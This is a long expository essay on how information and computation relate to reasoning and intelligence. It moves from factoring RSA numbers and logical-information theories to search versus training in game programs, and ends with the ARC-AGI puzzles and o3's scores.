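In late November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast way to factor numbers, with a running time that grows only as a power of the number of digits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* found no confirmation, and the Anthropic paper that many expected to contain the method did not concern RSA. If such a method exists, it would reduce billions of GPU-years to a short calculation without any new information about any particular key.

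### Why standard theory finds that nobody learned anything

Factoring the number adds no information by either of the two standard measures. Claude Shannon's entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, given a probability distribution. A random choice of two 125-digit primes has about 814 bits of entropy. Once someone has seen the product, only one pair of primes fits, so the remaining entropy is already zero before the months of computing begin.

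The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Given RSA-250 as input, a program of a few lines can print its factors by trial division. It would run for far longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. By this measure too, the factors add almost no information to the number.

Both measures assume an observer with unlimited compute, and Finzi and colleagues identify a paradox that follows. In the classical theory, the total information doesn't depend on the order of observations. But order matters to a real observer, as factoring shows. Someone who sees two primes first can quickly multiply them, so the product is no surprise, whereas someone who sees the product first may be unable to factor it and so finds the primes surprising. Public-key cryptography depends on this difference in difficulty.

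### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers met the same problem in logic. In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the information in a sentence by the possibilities it rules out. The premises of a valid argument together rule out every possibility that the conclusion does, so by this measure deduction never adds information. Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in the early 1970s. He thought that if deduction added no information, it would be hard to explain why anyone proves theorems.

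Theories of knowledge have a related problem called logical omniscience. In standard epistemic logic, which Hintikka also founded, a person knows whatever holds in every possibility compatible with what they know, so they know every logical consequence of their knowledge. By that definition, anyone who knew an RSA public key would also know the private key, because the public key entails it, and RSA could not keep messages secret.

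Hintikka answered the scandal by separating two kinds of information. Depth information counts only consistent possibilities, and deduction cannot increase it. Surface information also counts possibilities whose contradictions no one has found yet. Deduction increases surface information when the reasoner has to consider more objects together than the premises involve, as when a geometer draws an extra line to prove something about a triangle.

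Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in 2009 that Hintikka's account leaves out propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Propositional inferences bring in no new objects, so on his account they are all uninformative. Yet nobody knows a fast general method for deciding which of them are valid, and most experts think there is none. Factoring is an example, because "these two numbers multiply to give RSA-250" can be written as a large propositional formula about the binary digits of the two numbers. On Hintikka's account, the team that used 2,700 core-years to factor RSA-250 would have gained no information from working out what that formula entails.

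D'Agostino and Floridi's own answer relies on what they call virtual information, which a reasoner supposes for the sake of argument without having it. A reasoner can infer B from "A or B" and "not A" using only the information in the premises. But to infer C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C", the reasoner has to suppose A, then suppose B, and see that C follows each time. D'Agostino and Floridi grade inferences by how deeply these suppositions must be nested. At any fixed depth, the time a reasoner needs grows only as a power of the size of the problem.

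Factoring 8051, which is 1111101110011 in binary, shows how suppositions accumulate. Since the number ends in 11, one factor must end in 01 and the other in 11, but this does not settle which of them is smaller. The solver supposes one of the two and moves on to the next digit, where there is another choice. For RSA-250, these suppositions could be hundreds deep. This account seems to describe well why such searches are hard, but it is a less good measure of how much computation they take, since a deduction with shallow suppositions can still take billions of steps.

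### Probabilities that change through thought alone

The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change without new evidence. He called such probabilities evolving or dynamic. One of his main examples was chess, where a player's estimate of a position changes with analysis even though the pieces have not moved.

To apply Good's idea to 8051, suppose a solver knows that the number is the product of two primes and starts by giving each of the 24 candidates for the smaller one the same probability. The uncertainty is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Each failed division removes a candidate. After 22 failures only 83 and 89 remain, each with a probability of one half, so the uncertainty has fallen to one bit although the solver has observed nothing new about the world. Fermat's method removes all 4.6 bits in one step.

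This breaks the usual rules, which require a probability of 1 for anything the reasoner's information entails. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, admitted the difficulty in 1967. He noted that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to satisfy his theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

Ian Hacking replied the same year with what he called "slightly more realistic" personal probability. In his version, a statement remains possible for a person until that person knows it to be false. Someone can know P and know that P implies Q without knowing Q, because they have not yet put the two together. When they do, their probabilities may change. Hacking's account describes real people much better than Savage's, but it offers little guidance on which probabilities they should have before they finish thinking.

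The usual argument for stricter rules is that they protect a person from bets that are certain to lose. An opponent can exploit a solver who gives 83 a probability of 1/24 only after doing the division, so an opponent with no more compute than the solver may not be able to profit.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues built a theory on this idea in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if it is true and nothing if it is false. Each day's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. A separate process slowly proves theorems and announces them. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits over time.

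The criterion guarantees a good deal:

- The price of each statement settles down, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.
- If an efficient procedure can generate a sequence of provable statements, their prices approach 1, often long before the proofs appear.
- If no efficient method can predict a sequence of statements better than by a fixed frequency, the prices approach that frequency in the long run. Far-off digits of π would get about one in ten each.

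If no efficient method can predict the next-to-last binary digit of the smaller factor of hard RSA numbers better than a coin toss, then over a long sequence of these numbers, a reasoner that meets the criterion should give a probability of about one half to that digit being 1. After someone publishes the factors, the probability should move to 0 or 1.

All these guarantees concern the long run. A reasoner can be badly wrong for the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion guarantees nothing about the probability the reasoner assigns to a statement about RSA-250 this year. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow to use. The theory gives a coherent account of what it means to reason well with limited compute, but a solver can't use it to decide whether to try another division or switch to Fermat's method.

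Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that philosophers should use the theory of how the computation needed to solve problems grows with their size to decide what someone knows. One of his examples was the largest prime then known, 2^43,112,609 − 1. There are infinitely many primes, so "the smallest prime larger than that" describes exactly one number, but nobody would say they knew it. Aaronson suggested that the difference between describing the number and knowing it is having an efficient way to get from the description to the digits.

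That seems right about the prime, and it explains why someone can see RSA-250 and not know its factors. But complexity theory describes how the computation required grows over a whole family of problems. Any single number can be factored very quickly by a program that already contains the factors and prints them. Applying the theory to one number therefore requires counting the program's length as well as its running time.

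### Two ways to charge for time

The theorist Leonid Levin, who devised the universal solver described earlier, found a measure that counts both. For a string x it is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p),

where p is any program that prints x, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. The formula comes from taking the logarithm of the bound on that solver's running time, 2^ℓ × T.

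Under Levin's measure, a program that contains the smaller factor of RSA-250 and prints it needs about 415 bits for the factor and very little for time. Trial division has a much shorter program, but its running time adds roughly 415 bits, because searching 2^k possibilities adds k bits, the same as storing the answer. Running the number field sieve adds only about 67 bits for time, if each core performs two billion steps a second for 2,700 core-years, but its program is long. If a compact version took 30,000 bits, or about four kilobytes, storing the answer would have the lower total.

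The sieve does better than stored answers when there are many numbers to factor, because its program counts only once, while each stored answer adds 415 bits. On the same assumption, the sieve needs fewer bits in total after a little over seventy numbers. This seems a good reason to test intelligence on many problems, since a memorised answer is hard to beat on a single problem.

Levin's measure gives little weight to time, though. It counts the logarithm of the running time, so running a thousand times longer adds only about ten bits. A supporter of the information-and-compute view who wanted to penalise slow thinkers would find this penalty much too small. The logarithm comes more from the mathematics of searching through programs than from any judgement about how much time should matter.

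In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe adapted Legg and Hutter's score, which let an agent think for a billion years before each move, into a more practical test. They made three main changes. They included running time in the measure of an environment's complexity, as Levin's measure does, so the environments have to respond quickly. They balanced rewards and penalties so that random behaviour earns zero on average, which stops a fast but aimless agent from collecting points through speed alone. They also limited physical time. The test starts with simple environments and short time slots, then makes them harder and longer when the agent does well. They called it an "anytime" test because an examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

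This makes the score depend on speed, but it still doesn't equalise compute. A program on a thousand processors could score higher than the same program on one because it can consider more moves in each slot. That is appropriate if the aim is to find out which agent will do better in a world with deadlines, but to compare methods of reasoning, the examiner would also have to fix the hardware.

### Separating structure from noise

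Finzi and colleagues ask what an observer with a limited budget can learn from data. Their observer considers every model that runs within a time limit T, and chooses the one that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

length of the model + expected value of log₂(1/P(X)),

where P(X) is the probability that the model gives the data. The length of the best model is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the second term for that model is the time-bounded entropy. In plainer words, epiplexity is the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it.

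For an invented example, suppose that three models can run within the limit and a data set contains a million bits.

| Model | Length in bits | Bits still unpredicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 900,000 | 900,100 |
| Moderate | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
| Elaborate | 400,000 | 690,000 | 1,090,000 |

The moderate model is the best choice, so the data have an epiplexity of 50,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 700,000 bits. If a tighter limit ruled out both of the longer models, the epiplexity would fall to 100 bits and the entropy would rise to 900,000 bits. An observer with that tighter limit could learn much less from the same data.

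In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's loss measures how badly it predicts the data, and falls as the network learns. The area under the loss curve and above its final level gives a rough estimate. A more careful method compares the predictions of a teacher network and a student network as training proceeds.

Finzi and colleagues tested the paradox about order by training models on the same data in different orders. Some orders led to higher training loss but also to higher epiplexity and better performance on tasks unlike the training data. In the classical theory, reordering data cannot change its total information. The result suggests that harder prediction problems can force a model to build structure that it can use elsewhere. Finzi and colleagues also discuss the game program AlphaZero, which learned from the rules of its games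 alone.

The factors of RSA-250 took months of computing to find, but they have low epiplexity, meaning they contain hardly any structure. They are two strings of digits that look random and don't help factor any other number. The number field sieve, the method mathematicians devised and that was used to find them, does contain structure. It works on every number of this kind, and later teams used it for RSA-260 and RSA-896.

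Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular new task, because it measures how much structure a model contains, not whether that structure is relevant. A model could learn a lot about chess openings without getting better at arithmetic. Epiplexity is also hard to use for comparing minds, because it describes data as seen by an observer with a given budget and does not rank two observers who use the same budget in different ways.

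### Do reasoners with unlimited compute always tie?

Someone could argue that the fixed-information view gives no way to rank reasoners unless their compute is limited. With unlimited compute, all reasoners that start with the same prior and see the same evidence can apply Bayes's rule exactly, so they must end with the same beliefs and tie.

Ideal reasoners tie by definition, but unlimited compute does not make a reasoner ideal. A solver whose list of primes leaves out both 83 and 97 cannot factor 8051 by trial division, however long it runs. Real reasoners also stop at different points, and someone who gives up after ten divisions has inferred less from 8051 than someone who finishes. We can rank all of these reasoners under the information-only view. We can also rank reasoners with different priors, although we would then be partly ranking what they started with.

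The fixed-information view cannot give credit for a better method. Trial division, Fermat's method and the number field sieve can all factor RSA-250 given unlimited time. Most people would say that a solver who factored 8051 by noticing that 90² − 8051 = 49 is a square had shown more intelligence than one who tried 23 primes, yet both find the same factors and differ only in the number of steps. So the argument is right in a narrower form: a supporter of the fixed-information view needs a compute budget to rank reasoners who would all eventually find the answer.

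The time limit can decide which solver does better. Suppose one solver starts trial division immediately, while another spends an hour writing a sieve. The first does better if the number has a small factor or the time limit is ten minutes, but only the second can factor a hard eighty-digit number within a day. Neither is the better reasoner at every time limit, and a single score for both would depend on how often the examiner chose each kind of number and each time limit.

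## Game-playing programs: what search adds to fixed rules

The rules of chess, Go and Hex determine the value of every position. In principle, a player could find these values by starting from finished games and working backwards. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Working back to the opening would label every chess position as a win, a loss or a draw, but nobody has nearly enough compute to do it. Perfect play is possible in smaller games. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. The program MoHex plays it perfectly on boards of up to nine cells by nine.

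Games differ from factoring in that nobody knows a quick way to check that a chess move is the best available. Programs therefore have to estimate how good a position is, and two programs that start with the same rules can differ greatly in how well they do this.

### How a network and a search work together

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced in October of that year, learned Go by playing against itself and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its two parts. One is a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. This is the program's immediate judgement. The other is a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by repeating a short routine called a simulation:

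1. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest value of Q + U, then does the same at the next position, and so on. Q is the average of the evaluations it has already collected after that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier simulations that went through it.
2. When the program reaches a position it has not examined before, the network evaluates that position once.
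3. The program includes the new evaluation in the average for every move along the path, and adds one to each N.

After many simulations, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.3, and that U is exactly P/(1 + N). After ten simulations, A has nine visits and an average of 0.50, while B has one visit and an average of 0.45. A's total is 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 and B's is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, so the program tries B next. If the new evaluation is 0.75, B's average rises to 0.60 and the program keeps returning to it. B might end up with 1,200 of 1,600 visits, although the network initially gave A the higher probability.

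Training then stores this result in the network. AlphaGo Zero plays a game against itself, searching before every move. After the game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to each move's share of the search visits, and its estimates of winning are closer to the game's actual outcome. In the example, the probability of B would move from 0.3 towards 0.75. The next search starts from these better guesses and produces still better ones for the network to learn.

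The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, running 1,600 simulations (about 0.4 seconds) for each move. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. The self-taught player started with less information and became stronger by using compute to work out the consequences of the rules.

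### Two thousand points from five seconds

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the ratings are R_A and R_B, the expected score of player A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Chessbio's *Rapid rating* gives the example of a player rated 1500 who meets one rated 1700 and can expect to score about 0.24.

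Silver and colleagues rated a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, in a tournament with its predecessors. Each program had five seconds a move. They also entered the network without search, which played the move it gave the highest probability. The last column below is calculated from the ratings using the Elo formula.

| Program | Rating | Expected score of the network alone against it |
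|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | about 1 in 211,000 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 1.9 per cent |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 37 per cent |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | |

Search therefore added 2,130 points to the same network with the same rules. Nobody played enough games to test the predicted score of one in 211,000, which depends on Elo's assumption that differences in strength add up along a chain of opponents. The formula can be checked for smaller gaps. It predicts that AlphaGo Zero should score 87 per cent against AlphaGo Master, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games in a separate match with two-hour time controls.

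The smaller version ran about 4,000 simulations a second. At that speed, five seconds would allow 20,000 simulations, which is a little over 14 doublings from a single evaluation. Each doubling therefore added about 150 points on average. The larger network was probably slower, so each doubling would have added slightly more.

The bottom of the table supports a different conclusion, that a newer network without search can nearly match an older program that searches. AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015, searched on 176 graphics chips in this tournament. A single network from two years later played almost as well without looking ahead.

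A later program, AlphaZero, applied the same method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it examined 80,000 chess positions a second in its match against the leading chess program Stockfish, which examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and lost none. It clearly chose better positions to examine, but the position count understates how much computation it used. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of AlphaZero's network as 27.6 million parameters. If each evaluation uses every parameter at least once, AlphaZero performed more than two trillion multiplications a second. Stockfish would have needed over 30,000 operations per position to match that, which is probably more than it used.

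### Exchanging training for search in Hex

AlphaGo Zero's ratings compare no search with a lot of search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex to find out how much training a given amount of search can replace. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had every pair of snapshots for the same board size play 1,024 games. He then matched the best snapshots against MoHex to set perfect play at zero Elo.

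Until they neared perfect play, the best networks gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. That is 150 points per doubling, or a score of about 70 per cent against an opponent with half the training compute. Jones rounds this to two wins in three and compares it to a simple game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much compute also wins that game two times in three. Perhaps each program has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, though Jones does not claim to have shown this.

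Jones then took snapshots trained for the 9×9 board and varied their search during play from one position, or node, to 512. All had used 64 nodes in training. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which refits his data, points out that differences in a given snapshot's strength therefore come entirely from test-time search. For the same playing strength, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times as much test-time compute, and ten times more test-time compute could replace about seven times as much training compute.

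If that rate holds over the whole range, replacing a 512-node search takes about 200 times more training. Training can't replace any more search than that, since a program must search at least one node. Adding search also has a limit, since no snapshot could do better than perfect play. As its search grew, each snapshot improved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Jones measured the rate for one simple game with small networks, so it may be quite different for other games or larger networks.

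Jones had expected test-time compute to be needed in much smaller amounts than training compute. He explains that the two trade so evenly because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare for all of them. The total compute therefore depends on how often the program plays, and training, like the number field sieve, becomes worthwhile over many problems. In the refitted data, a 512-node search takes about two billion operations. Jones's largest training runs used about 10¹⁷, enough for nearly 50 million such searches.

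*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that rating also rises with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) suggests that, if the pattern extends to Go and chess, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so a smaller one may play better when time is limited.

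### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to do as much of the computation as possible during training. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. The resulting program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one rated highest, without searching through the moves that could follow.

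The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in blitz games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost positions while programs play on, people and programs rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network's only input is the current position, so it cannot plan to avoid a draw by repetition. In a winning position it may rate several moves at nearly 100 per cent and switch between ways of winning until it draws or even loses. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose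 the move when the network's top five all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed that the network was winning. Some of the network's wins on Lichess therefore needed a little search at the end.

In their own tournament, Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, with and without search:

| Program | Move probabilities alone | Position evaluations alone | 400 simulations |
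|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The 270-million-parameter network had an Elo rating of 2,299 in this comparison, and the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data had 2,711. By the Elo formula, the network would score about 8.5 per cent of the available points against Stockfish. Stockfish had used a great deal of search to produce the training data, but the network lost much of the benefit.

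The tournament also included a second version of Stockfish with 1.5 seconds for each position. The first version used about the same total time, because it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move and a typical position has around 30. Yet the second was 224 points stronger. It could drop bad moves early and look further into good ones. This is one of the few comparisons that nearly fix both information and compute, so the two versions differ mainly in the quality of their method.

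### Twenty seconds in poker

In two-player poker, the rules and the visible cards determine a balanced strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run, even though they do not reveal the opponent's hand. But no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so nobody can compute that strategy exactly.

In *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, the computer scientist Noam Brown (2024, transcript on VoiceTube) recalls a 2015 match in which the poker program he worked on as a doctoral student lost badly to four leading professionals. The program had played almost a trillion hands in training, while a professional plays perhaps 10 million in a lifetime. But it made every decision in about 10 milliseconds, while the professionals sometimes thought for minutes. Brown then found that letting the program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved its play as much as making the model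 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

That figure is presumably an extrapolation, since Brown had scaled his models up only a hundredfold in three years. It is also far more favourable to thinking than the rate in Hex, where going from 10 milliseconds to 20 seconds, a 2,000-fold increase, would replace roughly 640 times as much training if the rate held over that range. Brown himself rounds the Hex result to a tenfold increase in thinking for a tenfold increase in training. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the notes to a 2025 interview with Brown, puts the advantage of test-time compute at 1,000 to 10,000 times. The exchange rate between thinking and training evidently varies.

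The design of his next program, Libratus, suggests why search helped so much in poker. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm explain that its precomputed strategy sorted the 2.4 billion possible hands of the last betting round into 1.25 million groups and treated every hand in a group alike. During play, Libratus searched for a new strategy for the later rounds that treated each hand separately, which restored detail left out of the stored strategy to save space.

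Libratus, a poker program, played the strongest earlier program with and without search. Using only its precomputed strategy, it lost by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, which is roughly even. With search, it won by 63 ± 28. In 2017 it beat four top professionals by an average of 147 over 120,000 hands. In that match Libratus also had some new evidence, because each night it computed responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

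More search did not always help. An older kind of search assumed that the opponent would keep to the precomputed strategy. In one simplified poker game, this search increased the amount a perfect opponent could win from 41 units to 397, while the safer method used in Libratus reduced it to about 10. Later methods needed much less compute. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* describes a program that beat two earlier leading programs while running on a four-core processor. Play of that strength would previously have required a supercomputer.

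### Who gains more from a longer clock?

World Chess describes classical chess as giving each player at least an hour, and blitz as giving each ten minutes or less. In three samples of blitz tournaments, where players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time, results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' overall ratings. Most of the difference between strong and weaker players must therefore come from judgements they can make quickly.

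This does not show how much better people play with more time, because the ranking would stay the same if everyone lost 300 points in blitz. Subtracting a player's blitz rating from their classical rating doesn't measure the improvement either, because each list compares players only with others at the same speed. *Real engine ELO*, a forum discussion (Kominek, 2026), is about why Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3,800 in blitz but 3,600 in rapid chess. The ratings differ because the lists are separate and faster games widen the gaps between programs, not because Stockfish played worse with more time. This fits the idea that extra search matters less once both sides already have plenty, but it doesn't show how quickly the gain shrinks.

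The ratings above give a rough estimate of what programs gain from more time. Going from the network's move probabilities alone to 400 simulations takes 8.6 doublings. Each doubling was worth about 65 points for Leela and 80 for AlphaZero in chess, and about 150 for AlphaGo Zero in Go. Increasing a player's time from 5 per cent of normal to the full amount is a little over four doublings, so a program would gain roughly 280 to 650 points at these rates. It would probably gain less if it was already searching millions of positions, since later doublings tend to be worth less, as Jones's curves show for Hex.

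Programs that search probably gain more from extra time than people do overall. Their owners can also add processors, which allows more search in the same time, and people have no equivalent. But a program that doesn't search gains nothing from extra time. Brown's 2015 program would have played the same way with an hour for each decision, and so would the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues. The network's grandmaster rating came from blitz, where its human opponents had very little time to think. They would presumably have done better against it in classical games.

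### Time bought during play and time stored in training

These results can be read as support for the scaling view, since AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 points from five seconds of search with no new information about Go. They can also be read as showing that much of this thinking can be done in advance and stored in a trained network as judgement, so a program that answers instantly may be relying on years of earlier computation. Both readings are right, since AlphaGo Zero's network acquired its judgement by learning from searches. Neither supports a version of the fixed-information view that leaves out compute, because the rules stayed the same while the programs improved through compute used in training or during the game.

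Stored judgement can also do things that are hard for search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a Leela network recognising a fortress, a position in which the weaker side cannot be dislodged, and finding the only move that draws. A search twenty moves deep would find no win for the stronger side, but that would not rule out a win on move fifty.

Programs overtook the best human players long ago, and recent work focuses more on what the networks have learned. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. Using a single evaluation for each move, it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Even a single evaluation involves some step-by-step computation, because BT4 has 15 layers and each works on the output of the one before.

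The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from 19 April 2026 of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela with search, a gap that predicts a score of about 77 per cent for Stockfish against Leela. Stockfish has adopted part of AlphaZero's approach since losing to it. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as combining classical search with a neural network that helps it evaluate positions.

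All of these searches were built for games. In a 2023 interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Brown said it was an open question whether anyone could find a general way to use extra computation when answering. Language models that reason at length before they answer have since provided one, but its results can be uneven. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known case of a language model reaching competition-level chess by reasoning in words.

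## ARC-AGI: a test that tries to fix what the test-taker starts with

AlphaGo Zero needed millions of practice games to get good at Go, but a Go rating measures how well a program plays, not how much practice it needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that such ratings are therefore a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can raise a program's skill as far as they like by supplying unlimited practice or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, but we can't assume the same about a program.

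Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with, what it experienced and how far it had to generalise. He then built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), meant to give people and machines roughly the same starting information.

### What the formula counts

In Chollet's formula, each task contributes roughly

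skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The full version averages this over many tasks, weighted by how much they matter to whoever is measuring, and over the different courses of training the system might go through. Apart from skill, each quantity is a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has before training.
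- Experience is the relevant information that training adds, summed step by step. If a slow learner needs the same information twice, it counts twice.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that gets every training example right.

Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long, and a system starts with 20 of those bits and learns the other 80 in training. The shortest program that fits the training examples, suppose, leaves out 40 bits needed for new cases. If skill counts as 1, the system scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. A slower learner that needs to see everything twice scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.6), or about 0.22. If a developer builds in 90 of the 100 bits, at most 10 can be missing, so the score is at most 0.1.

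The formula doesn't include time or compute. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that someone could add, but he thought information was the most useful one to focus on. His definition therefore belongs to the information-only version of the fixed-information view, though unlike Legg and Hutter's score, it penalises a system for what it already knows. A program that searches every line of play in chess to the end is very short, so a system like AlphaZero, which starts with the rules and a search procedure, already has nearly all of the solution. Oddly, AlphaZero would get very little credit for learning chess, even though the short program could never finish running.

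### One puzzle, from examples to answer

Each ARC puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, 3.3 on average, and a further input grid. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then draw the missing output at the right size with every cell correct. Chollet allowed three tries.

The puzzles are meant to require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions people seem to be born with. These include the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things act with goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have positions, insides and symmetries. The puzzles use no words and no pictures of real things.

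In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is an invented miniature of it, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R . . . B .` | `. . . R B .` |
| Example 2 | `. B . . R .` | `. B R . . .` |
| Test | `R R . . . . B` | ? |

After the first example, the rule might be "move red three cells to the right" or "move red to the fourth cell". The second example rules out both, because red moves two cells to the left and stops at the third cell. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both examples and gives the answer `. . . . R R B`.

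The rule "make the cell beside the blue one red, and erase all other red" also fits both examples, because red is only one cell wide in each. It would give `. . . . . R B`. People reject it because they expect an object to keep its size when it moves. So the examples do not strictly entail the answer in the way that the digits of 8051 entail its factors. The answer follows only for a solver who shares the puzzle-maker's assumptions.

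More compute helps because a solver can test any proposed rule against the examples, which serve as a partial verifier. Chollet suggested a program that builds candidate rules from a small language of basic operations and keeps the best three. He warned that the simplest rule that fits the examples would not always be right for the test.

Chollet had little evidence that people could solve the puzzles. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each one, and he hoped to collect proper data later. In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop to run the tests and competitions, released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), more than 400 untrained people tried those puzzles to check that people could solve all of them. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first set and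 about 300 on one from the second.

### o3 at two budgets

Computers did badly on ARC-AGI for five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models hardly helped, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. Some competitors that year let a model keep training during the test, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best of them scored 55.5 per cent.

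In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results on 100 semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to companies whose models it tests. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 per cent. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 per cent. The extra attempts roughly halved the failures, but o3 solved only about 1.6 more puzzles, on average, for each doubling of compute. The time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, presumably because many attempts ran at the same time.

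ARC Prize now estimates the cost at $26 a puzzle with the smaller budget and $4,560 with the larger, so each additional puzzle solved with the larger budget cost about $38,000. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

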